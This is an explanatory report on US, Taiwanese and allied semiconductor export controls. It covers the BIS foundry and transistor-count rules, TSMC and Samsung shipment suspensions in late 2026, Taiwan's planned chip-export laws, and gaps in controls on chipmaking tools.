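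The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count, saying the rule gave no guidance on them. Designers add these non-working transistors to keep the layout even, which improves yield, and counting them could push a harmless chip over the limit. BIS had told foundries to include "both active and passive" transistors when they estimate the count from the GDS file, which may mean that dummies count.

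CSIS notes that foundries do most of the compliance work, because they have to collect, check and report the information. BIS chose to regulate foundries because only a few companies can make 3A090.a chips, which makes them simpler to regulate than their many customers. BIS also argued that most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in trusted places, who could carry on without licenses. It expected only 375 more license applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions that would take a total of 385 hours. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems optimistic if many of them involve tracing who owns a company.

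CSIS also questioned whether BIS has the staff and technology to enforce its new rules. Most of CSIS's examples concern the AI Diffusion Rule and its national quotas, but the same doubt applies to foundry reports, which are useful only if BIS staff read them and follow up.

### Was the rule still in force?

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This also cast doubt on the foundry rule. The foundry rule required TSMC to treat a chip as 3A090.a, but the AI Diffusion Rule imposed the license requirement for sending such a chip to most of the world.

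Orders from companies known to be Chinese were not much affected, since an older requirement covered them. The doubt was about customers elsewhere. If a little-known designer in Singapore ordered bare accelerator dies, TSMC would presume that the dies were in 3A090.a. But if the worldwide requirement had lapsed, TSMC could argue that it didn't need a license to send them there, and it would have had little reason to seek confirmation from anyone. A Chinese company ordering through a front would choose a place like Singapore for that reason.

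BIS seems to have still considered the foundry rule active. On April 7, 2026, six days before unvetted designers were due to lose their automatic status, it moved the date to December 31. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers. An agency wouldn't normally extend a deadline in a rule it had abandoned, but the extension didn't mention the worldwide license requirement, so it left the main question open.

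In June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to close this gap by tightening the rules so that foundries could not make advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had confirmed a week earlier that sales to such subsidiaries need a license. But the license requirement helps only if the seller knows who owns the customer, and the foundry rule was meant for cases where the seller doesn't know.

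On August 6, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS about the foundry rule. He warned that foundries might take the May 2025 announcement to mean that they could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance stating that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. Alper, who reported on the letter for a news agency, also described uncertainty about whether the rule would be enforced.

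Moolenaar used Sophgo to show what could go wrong, but PowerAIR would have been a better example because Sophgo was openly Chinese and didn't need this gap. His own committee, the House Select Committee on China, added to the confusion with *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release about the letter. It states that the Trump administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, which would have left nothing to repeal.

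The doubt may not have changed much in practice. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many in the industry already believed the worldwide requirement still applied. TSMC also had good reason to be careful, because it was under investigation over Sophgo's order. Moolenaar's more realistic worry was that a foundry caught shipping to a front company could use the ambiguity as a defense.

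Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS kept the presumption about advanced chips and, in the same document, made it much harder for Chinese designers to overcome.

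## What happens when Chinese designers' advanced chips are presumed to need a license?

Since November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that wants TSMC or Samsung to make a modern logic chip has generally needed a US license, even for a phone or television chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries in January 2025 to presume that such chips were controlled AI accelerators, but a foundry or an approved packager could clear a small chip by counting its transistors. The November rule ended this option for Chinese designers. Both foundries reportedly suspended some shipments within days.

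BIS (2026) released the rule on November 15 with a press release that was about Chinese companies' remote access to computing power and didn't mention foundries. In the press release, BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

### Who lost which route

As 이 explains, a transistor count can no longer clear a chip if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of three US groups of countries of concern, which include China and Russia. The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil the same way.

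| Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based | Can a transistor count clear the chip? | Can approved or authorized designer status clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| China | No | No, because Chinese companies can't get either status |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No | Yes, if the designer qualifies |
| Taiwan, Japan or Germany, for example | Yes | Yes, if the designer qualifies |

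Either its location or its parent is enough to stop a designer from relying on the transistor count. The restriction covers both a Chinese-owned designer in Germany and a German-owned designer in Singapore.

Small and medium-sized designers had used the count most, because they usually lacked approved status. An independent start-up in Singapore must now get onto BIS's approved list or have the foundry apply for a license, because Singapore isn't in the groups of countries whose designers can be authorized without vetting. But the rule exempts chips going to American-owned companies in the five countries from the new license requirement if the seller reports the sales.

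Packagers lose business too. Six of the 24 packagers whose transistor counts BIS accepts are Korean, and 이 reports concern in South Korea about the effect on those six and on Samsung's foundry.

A Chinese designer can still have a foundry apply for a license, and a designer with an earlier BIS ruling that its chip isn't controlled can keep ordering it. BIS also kept an exception for chips still in development or production, according to Morrison Foerster, but only approved and authorized designers can use it.

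### Fronts in other countries

The presumption determines how a foundry must classify a chip, while the chip's destination and the customer's ownership determine whether the foundry needs a license. The distinction matters because the same rule abolished the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips that BIS had introduced in January 2025.

TSMC may have to presume that a die from an unknown designer in Japan is an advanced AI chip. But if the designer secretly works for a Chinese company and TSMC finds no Chinese parent, TSMC appears to need no license to deliver the die in Japan. In August the chairman of the House Select Committee on China had asked BIS to preserve a worldwide requirement for foundries. BIS instead limited the requirement to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion.

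That probably makes Singapore less attractive to front companies and countries off the list more attractive. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires foundries to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and the Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. But a front company that hides its owner well could still get through.

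### What TSMC and Samsung did

The foundries had four days to prepare, but a wafer takes months to make. Shipments already on their way on November 19 may be completed under the old terms until December 21, but this exception does not cover wafers that were still in the fab.

TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. It will generally limit these customers to its 28- and 40-nanometer processes, which the presumption doesn't cover because they use older, flat transistors. Even those chips can't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging, according to the same Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times.

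The limits on memory and packaging are sensible, though the presumption doesn't require them for older processes. A packager could put a harmless 28-nanometer die next to an advanced one. A big enough package of old silicon could also exceed the main total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800, which applies to chips from any process.

A designer could still build an accelerator on TSMC's older lines, but it would be a weak one. Google did so for its first AI chip, which it put into its data centers in 2015. That chip used a 28-nanometer process and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of

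$$92 \times 8 = 736$$

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has almost seven times as much. A modern design would beat Google's, but without HBM it would struggle to run large AI models.

TSMC also began checking customers' owners, packagers and shipping routes more closely. The checks cover orders placed through intermediaries in friendly places such as Japan and Europe, which is where the rule is weakest. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviews compliance. The closer checks may explain why some designers outside China are also waiting.

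Samsung is also holding back some processors, but neither foundry has said publicly which products it has stopped. The Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia all reported suspensions, so there is little doubt they happened. The number of wafers involved is unknown.

### Why a phone chip counts as a data-center chip

A phone processor is far too slow to be a controlled AI chip. Assume that one has a die of 110 square millimeters with 24.6 billion transistors, and that it performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is

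$$50 \times 8 = 400$$

That is a twelfth of the main limit and too low for any of the others.

BIS's allowance for consumer products doesn't help these designers either. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, the foundry must also presume that the chip is meant for data centers, so a phone company can't avoid the license requirement by pointing out that it makes phones.

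Until November, a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors would have passed the transistor count test. That test no longer applies, so a Wi-Fi chip with one billion transistors needs a license just as a phone processor does, if a Chinese company designed it and a foundry makes it at 16 nanometers or below.

Foundries have been making chips at 16 and 14 nanometers for about a decade, so the rule covers many ordinary products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, mentions television and car chips as well as phone chips. Faisal cites people briefed on the matter who say the rule affects many Chinese designers of car chips, as well as designers of self-driving chips.

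Morales describes the change as stopping foundries from relying on customers' specifications, but BIS had already done that for Chinese designers in January 2025. The new part is that TSMC can't rely on its own measurements either. Even if its engineers count one billion transistors in a Chinese Wi-Fi chip and are certain that it isn't an accelerator, TSMC still needs a license.

TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Xiaomi's own XRING O3 processor may be at risk, according to すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機* (2026). 박 reports that an industry source quoted by the Financial Times expects the US government to license consumer phone chips, but warns that waiting for approval could disrupt production considerably. Phone companies plan a launch around a particular processor, so they could miss most of a sales season if a license arrives three months late.

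By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a license for any of the suspended orders. That isn't very informative, since the rule was less than three weeks old and BIS doesn't publish its decisions on individual applications.

AI designers have worse prospects than phone companies. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming denial for some accelerators exported to China (Federal Register, 2026). It now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the seller meets certain other conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. But the policy covers only exports from the United States, so it wouldn't help a Chinese designer whose chips TSMC ships directly from Taiwan. A Chinese AI company may therefore find it easier to import an H200 than to have TSMC make an equally fast chip of the company's own design. That benefits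 Nvidia and is consistent with a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips.

### Judging the chip or judging the customer

BIS has tried to control foundries' work either by setting limits for chips and allowing any that fall below them, or by requiring a license for any advanced chip made for certain customers.

Limits on the chip do less damage to ordinary trade because the US government is worried about accelerators, not television chips. But a customer can lie about a chip's speed. BIS's transistor limit was harder to cheat, though a customer could still stay below it with small, efficient accelerators.

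If BIS looks at the customer instead, an openly Chinese designer gains nothing by splitting its chips or misstating their speed. But the January 2025 rule would probably have already stopped an order like Sophgo's. For Chinese designers, the November rule adds restrictions only on chips that would have passed the transistor count. Some of those were modest accelerators, and many were chips for phones, cars and cameras. Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI computing power the accelerators provided, so it is hard to know whether stopping them justified the rule's drawbacks.

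Customers can also lie about themselves. A foundry can inspect a die under a microscope, but it has no equally direct way to check a shareholder in the British Virgin Islands. Customer-based controls therefore work well against honest Chinese companies but badly against fronts, which are the most likely to supply Huawei. This is a reason to keep counting transistors, even for customers who seem harmless.

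The strictness toward phone chips may have one benefit for the United States, whether or not BIS intended it. If Chinese phone companies can't use TSMC, some will turn to SMIC and compete with Huawei for its advanced wafers. On SMIC's best process, the phone processor above would need a die of about 218 square millimeters. A wafer would hold about 280 of these, and with 0.2 flaws per square centimeter (an illustrative figure), about 65 percent would work. Making ten million processors a year would take

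$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{280 \times 0.65 \times 12} \approx 4{,}600$$

wafers a month. That is about 8 percent of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026, and nearly a quarter of the most it expected Huawei's Ascend accelerators to need. Huawei would notice the loss, but SMIC may well refuse the phone companies and keep the wafers for AI. If BIS licenses the phone chips, as the industry expects, this pressure on SMIC disappears anyway.

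The presumption also creates more work for BIS, whose staffing CSIS had already questioned. One license can cover many shipments, so this work depends more on the number of chip designs than on the number of chips. Even so, approving Wi-Fi chips leaves officials less time for suspicious orders.

The license requirement gives BIS discretion over whether to approve an export, and applicants have to tell it about the chip and its buyer. The rule's stated aim is "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced production elsewhere, which is broader than stopping AI chips. The risk is that an administration could use its discretion to hold up harmless licenses for leverage in trade talks.

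As a compromise, BIS could let foundries clear the smallest chips again, using the Semiconductor Industry Association's proposed limit of ten billion transistors and no HBM or equally fast connection. If this limit were applied to Chinese designers, Wi-Fi chips and probably many television and car chips would no longer need a license, but high-end phone processors still would. The risk that somebody builds a small accelerator within those limits seems worth taking, because the current rule requires license applications for chips that no one suspects. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

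### China's response

China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the rule goes ahead, according to Faisal. The rule is already in force, but BIS could still soften it after the comment period. The ministry could retaliate in January, when its suspension of controls on 16 American entities ends, by letting those controls return. The US suspension of the Affiliates Rule also ends in January, so the US could let that rule return too.

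China had considered keeping its companies away from TSMC even before the November rule. In July, the commerce ministry was reportedly weighing a ban on the use of foreign chip manufacturing services (Shilov, 2026, *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*). The package under consideration would also have restricted exports of advanced AI models and training data, as well as foreign takeovers of important technology companies.

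If China barred its own designers from using the best foundry in the world, the ban would guarantee customers for SMIC and its Chinese rivals. It would also stop designers from building products that Washington can cut off with four days' notice. But it would increase competition for SMIC's scarce wafers.

A ban would make little sense as retaliation, because it would hurt Chinese designers and TSMC before it hurt any American company. It would also harm China less now than in July, since the United States has already cut off much of the business. It would now mainly hurt companies like Xiaomi and Oppo, which still have a good chance of getting licenses.

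## What do Taiwan's own laws restrict?

In early December 2026, sending an AI chip to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan does require permits for sensitive exports, keeps a blacklist that includes Huawei and SMIC, and limits where its chipmakers may build factories. Its government has promised the United States that it will go further, but its controls on AI chips are still only planned.

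| Taiwanese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export permits | Goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |
| Special list for China | 12 types of chipmaking equipment | In force |
| Entity list | Exports to named organizations, including Huawei and SMIC | In force |
| Investment limits | Chip factories in China and elsewhere abroad | In force |
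| Controls on AI servers and advanced chips | Probably all customers in China | Planned, with no date |

### Permits and blacklists

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", meaning goods with both military and civilian uses. Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it takes most of its list of these goods from the European Union. Applicants must tell the authorities what the goods are, who will use them and what for.

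Unlicensed exports to restricted areas carry criminal penalties of up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. China counts as a restricted area, but only for 12 types of chipmaking equipment. The list for China leaves out chips and the key materials for making wafers, and there is no matching criminal penalty for sending them, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026) by the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS.

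Prosecutors therefore have to charge chip smugglers with other crimes. In May 2026 the authorities detained alleged chip smugglers for the first known time, for falsifying documents, according to a Bloomberg article in Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The authorities suspected the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan. This charge requires proof that somebody lied on a form. If an exporter declares the goods honestly, officials can warn that the sale may break American law, but they may have no Taiwanese crime to prosecute.

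Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list in June 2025. The list governs exports of strategic high-tech commodities, so Taipei Times is probably too broad in saying that it bars Taiwanese companies from doing business with either one without government permission. The listing changed little for TSMC, which says it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. It probably mattered more to smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials, parts and services to Chinese chip factories.

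A list of names also does little against front companies, as the Sophgo case suggests. According to TechNews's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026), the ministry updated its list in June 2026, but it can only add front companies that it has identified.

### Where chipmakers may build

Taiwanese companies need their government's approval to invest in China. Since 2015, chipmakers have been able to apply to build 300-millimeter wafer plants there, provided the process is at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. TSMC built its Nanjing plant under this policy.

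Taiwan also wants to keep its newest processes from moving to friendly countries. In late 2025 officials described the policy as "N-2", meaning that plants abroad should use processes two generations behind Taiwan's newest. How strict this is depends on what officials count as a generation, since foundries often sell several versions of each process.

These limits protect Taiwan's know-how and its importance to the world economy, but they don't stop a designer in Shanghai from ordering wafers made in Taiwan. They also keep most production on TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan, where officials could check the chips if the law gave them grounds to.

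### The plan to match the American rules

Taiwan and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in 2026. The US cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent, and Taiwan promised investment in American industry and closer cooperation on export controls. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that because of the agreement, "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones". He confirmed a plan to put AI servers and advanced chips on the control list, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission, but gave no starting date, according to the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026).

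In June, people familiar with the trade talks had told Bloomberg that the controls would cover every customer in China and would probably apply to chips above a certain level of processing power. Such a threshold would resemble the one in the American category 3A090. Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of US policy but had not decided how far to go.

The ministry's plans became more specific in November. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that it intends to align Taiwan's regulations with the US foreign direct product rule. It's not obvious what that would mean in practice, because the US needs the rule to reach chips that TSMC makes outside US territory, while Taiwan can control chips leaving Taiwan with an ordinary export law. Most plausibly, Taiwan would restrict the same chips and customers as the US does. Copying the rule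 itself would matter only for goods made or resold abroad, such as servers assembled in Malaysia with Taiwanese chips.

On November 2, Taiwan's legislature held a hearing on how to change the law. Some legislators have proposed a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, which would

- add certain chips, key wafer materials, parts and manufacturing equipment to the controls
- raise the prison terms and fines
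- forbid exporters from evading the controls by shipping through a third country
- require the authorities to confiscate illegal profits.

Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told the hearing that the ministry could announce a longer list of goods for China under its existing powers, without a new article. That would be quicker than passing a law, and the list would be easier to update as chips improve. But a later minister could shorten the list just as easily, and the ministry can't raise the maximum sentence by announcement.

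None of this had become law by early December. On December 6 the ministry said, without giving details, that it was still "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*). Kung had said in June that work on the legal changes had begun, but that several ministries and agencies had to agree, including those responsible for national security, technology and finance (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長* (2026)).

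The plan's effect on foundries will depend on its details. It is mainly a response to the smuggling of Nvidia servers, and a rule written for servers could miss bare dies like those Sophgo may have received. If Taiwan copies the American performance limits without the presumption that advanced chips are controlled, a foundry might again be able to rely on a false datasheet. If the rule covers only customers located in China, it won't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from taking delivery there.

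### What a Taiwanese rule would add

The main advantage of a Taiwanese rule would be enforcement, since US law already requires licenses for these chips. BIS can demand answers from TSMC because TSMC fears a fine or the loss of American equipment. It has much less power over a small freight company in Taoyuan, and it can't send officers to search that company's office. Taiwanese prosecutors can get a warrant, seize phones and accounts, and question employees. In the Sophgo case, the missing evidence is about who arranged the order and where the dies went. Taiwanese investigators could look for any of that evidence in Taiwan, but they still couldn't get bank records or question witnesses in China.

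Prosecutors can already look for such evidence, but they must first suspect a crime under Taiwanese law. If the export itself were a crime, a suspicious shipment would be enough to start an investigation, and they would no longer have to find a forged document. Taiwan and the United States have no extradition treaty, so a Taiwanese charge is a more serious threat than a US one to a smuggler who stays in Taiwan.

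The planned fine of $92,500 wouldn't deter a large company. It would be less than 0.02 percent of the estimated value of Sophgo's order, whereas BIS could fine TSMC up to twice the order's value. A five-year prison sentence would be a stronger deterrent, because an employee who approves a suspicious order can't pass it on to shareholders. Confiscating illegal profits, as proposed, would also do far more than the current fine to make smuggling unprofitable.

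A Taiwanese rule could also stay in force if the US dropped its own. This is a realistic possibility, since BIS has already abolished its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and suspended the Affiliates Rule. But Taiwan would need to write its own limits into its regulations, because a rule that referred to whatever the US controlled at the time would weaken whenever the American one did.

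### Why Taiwan hesitates

As long as Taiwan and the US control the same chips, TSMC loses almost no lawful sales to Taiwan's separate rules, because it already needs an American license for those sales. But if the US allowed a chip that Taiwan still banned, TSMC would lose sales that Taiwan could have permitted. Linking Taiwan's rules automatically to the American ones would avoid this, but it would also let the US decide what Taiwan may export.

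In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a Taiwan-based researcher argued that Taiwan should review the organizations that the US listed before 2022 and fill gaps in its own entity list, but shouldn't adopt every American listing automatically. This seems right, though it would take more work than copying, because Taiwan could ask for evidence and its companies would be less exposed to listings that the US uses as leverage in negotiations.

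Taiwanese leaders have been uneasy about restricting chips before. In 2025 the government limited chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, then reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon. A quick reversal is less likely with AI chips, because Taiwan would be acting alongside its most important security partner rather than alone.

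Chinese retaliation is the larger worry. After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. In June 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland*, quoted an expert who warned that the planned controls would hollow out Taiwan's economy. That warning is propaganda, but China can retaliate. In April it introduced rules against companies and countries that cut off its supplies under foreign sanctions. An economist at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research warned that if Taiwanese and Chinese laws conflict, China could stop Taiwanese engineers working in cities such as Shanghai from leaving, according to SunMedia's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026).

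Chips and other electronics parts make up more than 80 percent of what Taiwan sells to China, so the government has good reason to keep any new control narrow. A limit based on processing power would not affect most of that trade. A Taiwanese version of the American presumption, which covers even Wi-Fi chips, would harm it much more.

On Monday, December 7, the day after the ministry's statement, Taiwan's main share index was down 5.1 percent and TSMC was down 5.3 percent. Noovo Info's *Taïwan envisage de plus stricts contrôles à l'exportation des puces* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article, attributes the fall to the announcement. But Nvidia had said the previous Friday that it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan and would publish its quarterly results late, and Monday was probably the first chance for investors in Taipei to react to that too. Nvidia's statement was arguably the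 bigger news, since the ministry had been talking about such controls since June.

American export rules are already delaying orders for Taiwan's server makers. Gigabyte has put some orders from Southeast Asia on hold while it waits for export licenses, and the region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. If Taiwan introduces its own permits, companies like Gigabyte will want both governments to use the same definitions and preferably the same paperwork. Otherwise they could have to wait for Washington's approval and then for Taipei's.

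### South Korea and Samsung

South Korea, Samsung's home country, also requires permits to export goods with military uses, based mainly on lists agreed by international groups such as Wassenaar. American limits on AI chips don't automatically become Korean law. Samsung was responding to BIS when it held back processors for Chinese customers in November 2026.

South Korea also protects its manufacturing know-how by designating certain chip processes as "national core technologies" and reviewing their transfer abroad. Like Taiwan's investment limits, these reviews make it harder to move a process to China but don't prevent a Chinese designer from buying wafers made with it.

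South Korea has another reason for caution, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China. If the US relaxed its rules and Taiwan kept a strict law while South Korea had none, Chinese designers could take their orders to Samsung. TSMC would lose the business, and China would still get the chips, though perhaps fewer of them, since Samsung has less advanced capacity. The case for a Taiwanese rule that can outlast the American one is therefore much stronger if South Korea adopts one too.

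## What would allied controls on chipmaking tools need to cover?

Keeping Chinese designers out of TSMC and Samsung has a lasting effect only if factories in China can't do the same work, and those factories still run mostly on imported machines. Five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses the companies' own figures to put their 2024 sales to Chinese customers at $38 billion. That was 39 percent of their revenue, and two-thirds more than in 2022, when the US introduced its broad controls.

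To hold back Chinese factories, controls would have to cover the machines that print circuits and those that etch, coat and inspect wafers, as well as parts and repairs for all of these machines. The US, Dutch and Japanese governments all block the most advanced machines, but they block much less of the rest, and their rules differ.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The closest line spacing it can print in one exposure is roughly

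$$\text{spacing} \approx 2k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and $k$ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine work use light of 193 nanometers. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35. With a $k$ of 0.28, which is about as low as a factory can manage, the limit is

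$$2 \times 0.28 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 80 \text{ nanometers}$$

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print lines a little over 30 nanometers apart in one exposure. ASML is the only company that makes these machines, and the Netherlands has not let it sell them to China.

SMIC therefore makes its 7-nanometer-class chips with DUV machines and a method called multiple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC had made the fins, the thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors:

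1. The DUV machine prints ridges 128 nanometers apart, which is easy for it.
2. A deposition tool coats the ridges with a thin film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a narrow wall on each side of every ridge.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two walls now stand where each ridge was, so the spacing is 64 nanometers.
5. The factory repeats the coating and etching with the walls as its new ridges, and the spacing falls to 32 nanometers.

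This produces only long parallel lines. The factory then needs more masks and exposures to cut the lines into circuit shapes, and it must align each exposure to within a few nanometers.

Every added step takes time and can ruin dies. Suppose that the method adds 30 steps to a chip and that each step leaves 99.5 percent of the dies unharmed (both numbers are only illustrative). Then the share that survives all 30 is

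$$0.995^{30} \approx 86\%$$

so the factory loses one die in seven before it counts any ordinary defects. It also ties up its lithography machines, because a layer that needs three exposures takes three times as long to print as a layer that needs one.

SMIC uses multiple patterning, which relies on deposition and etching tools to do much of what TSMC does with EUV light. Controls that cover only lithography machines would therefore leave out other tools that SMIC's method depends on.

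### SMIC's latest process

SMIC used its N+3 process for the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology that remains well short of the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's teardown of the chip, gives N+3's density as 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly higher than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which is several generations old.

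SMIC has not overtaken Intel, even though the finest metal wires on its chip are 32.5 nanometers apart, against 36 on Intel's newest process. Intel moved the power supply to the back of the chip, which let it space the wires on the front more widely and use an easier process. SMIC had to use quadruple patterning for its wires as well as its fins, and under the microscope the trenches that hold the wires have sloping walls.

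Nobody outside SMIC knows the yield of Huawei's Kirin chip. An analyst at TechInsights expects serious difficulties with it, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, but that forecast is based on the chip's structure rather than a count of working dies. Power consumption is easier to measure. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. The difference comes partly from Apple's better core design and partly from the TSMC process that Apple uses.

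SMIC could make denser chips without EUV. 虎嗅网 relays an estimate that SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, close to TSMC's first 5-nanometer process, if it used quadruple patterning on more layers. Experts consulted for *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that further steps would be profitable. SMIC may continue where an ordinary foundry would stop, because Huawei can't take its orders elsewhere and the Chinese state may be willing to cover the losses.

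SMIC also doesn't need many machines. Suppose that an immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 85 percent of the time, and has to expose each advanced wafer 40 times. These are plausible round numbers, not SMIC's own. One machine could then support

$$\frac{200 \times 24 \times 30 \times 0.85}{40} \approx 3{,}060$$

wafers a month, and about 20 machines would be enough for the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026. The committee's figures imply that ASML sold China about 245 lithography machines in 2024 alone. Many were simpler "dry" machines that can't do this work, but Chinese factories took 70 percent of the immersion machines that ASML sold that year, up from 26 percent in 2022. Even if nearly all of them went to factories making chips for cars and appliances, as the buyers said, a small diverted share would make a large difference to SMIC.

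### Where the three countries differ

Dutch controls matter most for lithography, because ASML has about 83 percent of that market. Japanese controls matter for much of the rest, because Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies in coating, etching, deposition and cleaning. The table is based on the committee's October 2025 account.

| What a control would cover | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules | Main gap |
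|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Closed to all of China | The Netherlands refuses exports; Japan makes no EUV machines | Little, for whole machines |
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Closed to all of China | Dutch controls for all of China since late 2023 | Machines delivered before then |
| Older immersion DUV machines | License needed for advanced factories | Limits for certain customers only | Other Chinese factories can buy them |
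| Etching, deposition and inspection | Closed to all of China if only advanced chips need the tool; otherwise a license for listed or advanced factories | Similar for the most advanced tools, but looser for listed companies | General-purpose tools, and allied sales to listed companies |
| Tools for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | License needed for plants making advanced memory | Looser limits on the same buyers | Unlisted sister companies |
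| Components and spare parts | Controls on some | Not aligned with the US | Chinese toolmakers can buy many parts |
| Servicing | Americans need a license to support advanced factories | No comparable ban | ASML and Tokyo Electron can maintain many machines |

In December 2026 the US Congress was still debating a ban on older DUV machines and the Dutch government still opposed it, so the most important gap in the table remained open.

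In December 2024, alongside its HBM controls, BIS tried to narrow the differences by extending US law to certain chipmaking tools made abroad if they contain a chip made with American technology, as practically every complex machine does. One rule covers advanced tools going anywhere in China, and another covers a wider range of tools going to particular listed companies. But BIS exempted 33 countries from these rules, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. An advanced tool that a Dutch company builds in Malaysia can therefore need an American license when the same tool built in the Netherlands does not.

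The US required a license to export ASML's NXT:1980i, an older DUV machine, only if the buyer was an advanced factory. The machine is standard equipment in 28-nanometer factories, but it can also produce 7-nanometer chips with multiple patterning. After the Dutch government restricted exports of the three newer models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled.

General-purpose etching and deposition tools raise the same problem, because factories use many of the same machines to make 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips. The committee proposes controlling every tool that can handle 300-millimeter wafers. That rule would be nearly impossible to design around, but it would also stop China from equipping factories for ordinary car chips. The committee wants that too, arguing that military equipment depends on older chips. Allied governments that want only to slow Chinese AI would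 have reason to object.

Making HBM requires tools to make the memory dies, drill connections through them and stack them. BIS restricts supplies to factories that make memory as advanced as that of China's CXMT, but it had not put CXMT on the Entity List by October 2025. CXMT's sister company, Changxin Jidian, faced no such restriction, and all five toolmakers were selling to it. The committee says the two companies support each other's work.

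### Parts and repairs

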